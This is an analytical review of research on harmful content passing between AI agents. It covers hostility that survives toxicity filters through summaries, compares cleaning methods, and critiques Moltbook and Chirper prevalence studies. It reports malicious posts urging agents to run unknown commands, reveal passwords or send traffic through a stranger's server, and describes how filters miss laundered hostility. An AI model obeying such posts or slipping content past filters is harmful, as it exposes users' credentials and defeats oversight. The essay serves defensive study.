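The study looked for "memory laundering," in which a summary might mention a heated exchange without repeating any insults, and so pass a filter, but still lead the next agent to reply with hostility. It measured this with the sub-threshold propagation gap (SPG), which is how much more toxic the next message is after a hostile start than after a neutral one, counting only cases in which the stored summary passed the filter.

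SPG(τ) = E[tox(vₜ₊₁) | tox(Mₜ) < τ, hostile] − E[tox(vₜ₊₁) | tox(Mₜ) < τ, neutral]

Here Mₜ is the summary at step t, vₜ₊₁ is the next message, tox is the Detoxify score, τ is the filter's threshold, and E is the average over all such cases.

With GPT-4o-mini, every summary scored below the 0.5 threshold. After a hostile start, summaries averaged 0.085, but the messages that followed the start averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 after a neutral start. The 0.141 average combines many harmless replies with a few very hostile ones. At least one in 20 of these later messages scored about 0.93 or higher.

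The summary did not cause all of this, because later agents also read the previous message in full. When Wang and colleagues showed them only the summary, the gap was 0.097. That is the best evidence that a summary can carry hostility on its own, but the average difference across all later messages in the same test was just 0.012. If every summary passed, the two measures should cover nearly the same messages, so an eightfold difference is hard to explain.

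The summarizer's instructions may also have contributed. They told it to capture the "tone of the discussion", so keeping the hostility was consistent with them. An agent that stores only facts, such as room numbers and complaint dates, might pass on much less hostility.

The gap fell to 0.049 when the discussion branched like a tree instead of running in a single line.

### Where cleaning works

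The researchers tried cleaning the text at different points with GPT-4o-mini. The table gives both the gap and the average difference in toxicity across all later messages.

| Treatment | Gap (SPG) | Difference across later messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.168 |
| Rewrite the finished summary | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| Keep hostile messages out of the summary | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| Rewrite hostile messages before storing them | 0.0006 | 0.007 |
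| Replace hostile messages with a placeholder before storing them | 0.0004 | 0.003 |

Cleaning messages before storing them worked best on both measures. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should clean text before summarizing it, because a summary may contain the hostile framing in a form the filter misses.

The data support a slightly different rule. It is safer to clean a message before either the summarizer or the next agent reads it. Cleaning a message before storage protects the summary and also stops the next agent from reading the original insult. Keeping hostile messages out of the summary also happens before summarization, but it left a gap of 0.103, apparently because the next agent could still read the hostile message itself.

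The 0.086 figure for rewriting finished summaries is also weak evidence of what summary cleaning can achieve. According to the paper's formula, the rewriter acts only on summaries that score above 0.5, and no summary in the untreated run did. It should therefore have changed almost nothing, but the difference across later messages fell from 0.168 to 0.024. The actual procedure may have differed from the published one.

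With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, an output filter lowered the toxicity of the final message from 0.121 to 0.020 but barely changed the gap, which went from 0.015 to 0.014. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that output filtering does not address hidden influence. But the original gap was less than two standard errors from zero, so there was little gap for the filter to reduce.

The name "output filter" is also misleading. The paper's appendix defines it as a filter that replaces a hostile message with a placeholder before the message enters the transcript or the summary. This same treatment almost eliminated the gap with GPT-4o-mini. The Llama result therefore provides little evidence about the filters that vendors put on a system's final answer.

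Rewriting finished summaries also worked better with Llama than with GPT-4o-mini. It cut Llama's gap to 0.003, while cleaning only the transcript left a gap of 0.005. The researchers suggest that the two models' safety training differs. Doing both reduced Llama's gap to 0.001, so a developer who doesn't know which pattern a model follows would do well to clean both.

### How far the results reach

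The toxicity study gives the wider reading of Microsoft's entry its first comparison in which hostile text from one agent changed what other agents wrote. But it used an older commercial model, a small open one, and a single automatic scorer, Detoxify. Because Detoxify both judged the summaries clean and measured the harm that followed, any blind spot affects both sides of the result. Wang and colleagues present their findings as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate for deployed systems.

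The hostility was also deliberate, and the setting encouraged hostile replies. An agent playing a participant in a political argument has more reason to match an insult than one writing a hotel report. The study measured the tone of replies rather than the quality of decisions, so it doesn't show whether a summary with prejudiced framing would lead the hotel chain's writer to rate a hotel lower.

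*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) tested four models to isolate how delivering a message changes another agent's action. Hiding or delaying a recommendation reduced violations in optional tasks, but withholding a message could also prevent an agent from finishing a task safely. The tasks were artificial and had only one action each. The messages were about what to do, so the results don't show how an agent would respond to abuse or prejudice.

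### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how often agents doing ordinary work use harmful language in their internal messages. The toxicity study also doesn't seem to have been repeated with newer models.

Researchers who read messages between agents usually look for problems other than harmful content. *CalBench* (2026) analyzed 36,858 direct messages between agents scheduling meetings, across seven models. The most frequent pattern, with 6,971 cases, was "availability gossip", in which one agent told another about a third agent's calendar. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) examined 210 tasks for unauthorized access and for private context sent to the wrong agent, problems that a correct final answer can hide.

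Even studies of "harm" may use the word to mean something other than harmful content. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) tampered with parts of a financial system with seven specialist agents and measured how far the effects spread. They define harm as deviation from an untampered run, so a changed account number counts.

An earlier paper, *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to testing for harmful messages behind a clean final output without actually doing so. It ranks agents by their influence on the final output, so that developers can put guardrails on only the most influential ones. The researchers built 30 agent workflows for ordinary tasks and wrote toxic queries for each. They estimate that checking every model call could triple a system's running time. Using the ranking to choose where to apply the checks reduced the delay by 27%.

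Their workflows could be used for the missing experiment if someone scored every internal message for harmful language. The toxic queries would show how far abuse travels once a user introduces it. To measure how often abuse appears when the user doesn't introduce it, researchers would need ordinary queries and realistic source material, including the occasional abusive hotel review.

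## Field observation: harmful content where agents write to each other

Companies rarely publish the messages their agents send each other at work. The messages can contain customers' data and the company's instructions, and a company that found abuse in them would have little reason to publicize it. Microsoft's announcement of its red team's year of testing reports nothing on harmful content in messages between agents. Agents can exchange a large number of messages. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a July incident at OpenAI.

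The largest public records of agents writing to each other come from social networks built for them. Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, resembles Reddit, except that agents post, comment and vote while people are only supposed to watch. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), these agents also have jobs elsewhere, for example as personal assistants or coding agents. Chirper is older and resembles X. Neither is the kind of system Microsoft had in mind, because the agents don't work on a shared task.

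### How much of Moltbook is harmful

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected 44,411 posts from Moltbook's first five days. Two researchers labelled a random sample of 381 by hand, using five levels:

- safe
- edgy: ironic or mildly provocative, without harm
- toxic: insults, harassment or hate speech
- manipulative: pressure through fear, flattery or demands for obedience
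- malicious: scams, theft of secrets and other explicit abuse

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched 91.86% of the researchers' labels on that sample, and the team then used it to label nearly all the posts.

In this study, the three harmful levels add up to 18.6% of posts. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) cites the study as finding that 27% of posts were harmful, but that figure covers every post not labelled safe, including the 8.4% labelled edgy, which are harmless by definition.

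The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a longer sample of 228,684 posts from late January to mid-February. A language model filtered out benign posts and sorted the rest into the same three harmful classes. Experts checked about 400 posts, and a cybersecurity specialist reviewed those flagged as malicious. The harmful share was 18.3%.

10a Labs also grouped the malicious posts into 74 classes. Some posts asked agents to run unknown commands or reveal the passwords they use for other services. Others offered free access to a model through a stranger's server, which could then read everything the agent sent. Much of this content is fraud or attacks rather than the hateful language in Microsoft's scenario.

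*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 40 days of Moltbook and labels 2.49 million posts and comments. The researchers started with 44,376 posts that already had labels and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then found 20 cluster centres for each label and gave every new text the label of the nearest centre. This method put 27.6% of the posts and comments in the three harmful classes.

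| Class | Jiang and colleagues | 10a Labs | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| All harmful | 18.6% | 18.3%, including 0.2% without a class | 27.6% |
| Edgy | 8.4% | Not used | 33.3% |

The first two totals are almost equal, but their make-up is very different. In the two larger studies, most of the harmful content is manipulative. 10a Labs' reviewers disagreed most about this class, and 10a Labs warns that its classifier may have put too many posts in it. The toxic class, which is closest to what Microsoft's user would find in a log, accounts for only 3–4% of the samples in those two studies.

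The 27.6% does not independently confirm the earlier results, because the 44,376 starting posts appear to be the ones that Jiang and colleagues labelled. The number and the categories are identical. Zerhoudi and colleagues say two human experts annotated the posts, but Jiang and colleagues hand-labelled only 381. GPT-5.2 labelled the rest, so its mistakes would carry over into the larger study.

### One hour of spam

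Jiang and colleagues counted 8,244 harmful posts, 4,995 of them in a single hour on January 31. Two-thirds of that hour's posts were harmful, so there were about 7,490 in total. 10a Labs found that an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute of that hour, all variants of a slogan ending in "No more humans". That leaves only about 2,500 posts from other sources. Even if GPT-5.2 labelled all of those as harmful, it must also have labelled at least about half of the slogans as harmful.

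The slogans also show a weakness in the labels. The most common topic in that hour, socializing, had 3,157 posts, so GPT-5.2 must have given nearly identical slogans different topic labels.

Without that hour, the harmful share in this sample falls from 18.6% to about 8.8%, and the toxic share from 10.4% to about 1.8%.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the peak differently. They found that the harmful share was higher in busier hours (a correlation of 0.77) and compare this to how people can lose their individual judgment in a crowd. A script that posts thousands of slogans in a minute is a simpler explanation for the busiest hour. The correlation across the other hours may partly reflect the platform's growth, since posts in the quiet first days were mostly greetings.

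The spam may also have distorted the 40-day study. About 86% of the posts that Jiang and colleagues labelled toxic came from that one hour. If Zerhoudi and colleagues built their toxic clusters from these posts, their method may recognize anti-human slogans better than ordinary insults, which could make their 3.1% figure too low or too high.

### A few accounts or many

On Moltbook, a few accounts produce a large share of the harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of it. Jose and colleagues studied 673,127 posts and found that ten agents wrote 24% of the political propaganda.

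*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyzed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper from April 2023 to May 2024. It scored the posts with Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity classifier, and counted a score above 0.5 as toxic. About 31% of agents had written at least one toxic post, and most toxic posts came from agents that each wrote a moderate number of them.

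If a few agents cause most of the harm, an operator can limit or remove them, but if many agents each cause a little, the operator has to check all of them.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted. Harm on Moltbook is both concentrated and widespread. Authors outside the ten worst wrote almost 80% of the harmful items, an average of about 18 per author.

The labels also differ. Perspective detects rude or abusive language, but only 11% of the harmful items in the 40-day Moltbook study are toxic, and the rest are manipulative or malicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues give only combined totals for the ten authors, so it is unclear whether insults are as concentrated as scams.

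The platforms also differ in how their agents act. A Moltbook agent runs on its owner's computer and posts through a public interface, which makes it easy for one person to flood the site. Chirper's software prompts each agent to choose its next action from a list, such as posting, replying or following someone, which probably makes it harder for one account to dominate.

Spam accounts for some of the concentration on Moltbook but not all of it. The author with the most harmful items wrote nearly identical comments. With that author excluded, the other nine still wrote about 18% of the remaining harmful content. For six of those nine, harmful items make up a similar share of each one's output (63–66%), so a single operator may be running all six. Zerhoudi and colleagues did not test this possibility. If it is correct, even fewer people are behind the harm than the number of accounts suggests.

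Where toxicity is widespread, a change to every agent's instructions might help. Hashemi and Macy asked 500 Chirper agents that had posted toxic content whether they would share one of their toxic posts again. In half of the prompts, they also told the agent to consider the harm the post could do. Those agents were 43% less willing to share it. The researchers measured only what the agents said they would do, not whether they later posted less toxic content.

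### Whether harm spreads between agents

Wang and colleagues' simulated discussions gave some support to the broader reading of Microsoft's entry. Evidence from the social networks is harder to interpret because agents there choose which posts to answer and which accounts to follow.

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that only 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts, which they take as a sign that the harm often originates with the commenter rather than the post. But only 3.1% of the items in their data are toxic. If posts are toxic at about that rate, and toxic posts attract about as many comments as other posts, toxic comments appeared under toxic posts nearly ten times as often as chance would predict. Agents may be picking up hostility from what they read. A simpler explanation is that some topics attract insults in posts and comments alike. Politics is the obvious candidate,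 since more than a third of political items were toxic.

Jose and colleagues found a similar but smaller pattern. Political propaganda made up 6.6% of comments under political propaganda posts, compared with 2.1% under posts that were neither political nor propaganda. But 69% of comments under political propaganda posts were neither political nor propaganda, and the researchers concluded that evidence of amplification was limited.

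On Chirper, agents that followed each other wrote increasingly similar posts over time. Agents that started without a personality prompt did too, so a shared starting prompt cannot fully explain the similarity. The similarity refers to the posts' general subject matter, not their toxicity. Hashemi and Macy describe their study as descriptive rather than causal.

None of this shows whether a harmful post changes an agent's work. If a Moltbook agent also has a job elsewhere, what it read on Moltbook could in principle affect that job, but 10a Labs did not measure whether agents acted on the malicious posts they encountered.

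### From a forum to a workplace

The 27% figures do not estimate how often agents at work send each other harmful messages, partly because agents may not have written all the posts. Huamani (2026) reported in the press article *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appeared to be posing as agents. Moltbook added a test in early February to keep people out, but according to 10a Labs, a person can get past it by hand or with a model's help. 10a Labs also cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence.

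Even when a model writes a post, a person may have asked for its content. Owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, so they can ask for a hostile agent. In the hotel example, by contrast, nobody asks the reading agent for abuse.

The platform's instructions also matter. Moltbook's agents regularly fetch a checklist from the site and follow it. Around the start of March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%. A rate measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another, even on the same site. The hotel's agents would have instructions about reviews and reports, and would have no reason to seek attention or promote a cryptocurrency.

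Agents use technical posts to report bugs and discuss tools, so these posts may resemble workplace messages more closely than other posts do. Jiang and colleagues labelled 93% of them safe. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled only 67% of technical items safe and nearly 20% harmful, although just 0.5% were toxic. The two studies disagree too much about the same forum to provide a rate for private systems, but both suggest that hateful language is uncommon when agents discuss technical matters. This is less reassuring for agents that read customer reviews, because the reviews themselves can contain abuse.

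People can encounter harmful text on Moltbook, but they have chosen to visit a public forum, whereas the user in Microsoft's scenario opens a log to understand a decision. Studies of public posts cannot document that kind of exposure. A real case could also stay private, since a manager who found a slur in a log would probably complain to the vendor rather than publish a record full of guests' details. To confirm such a case, an investigator would need the log and evidence that an agent had passed the text on and that the user had seen it.
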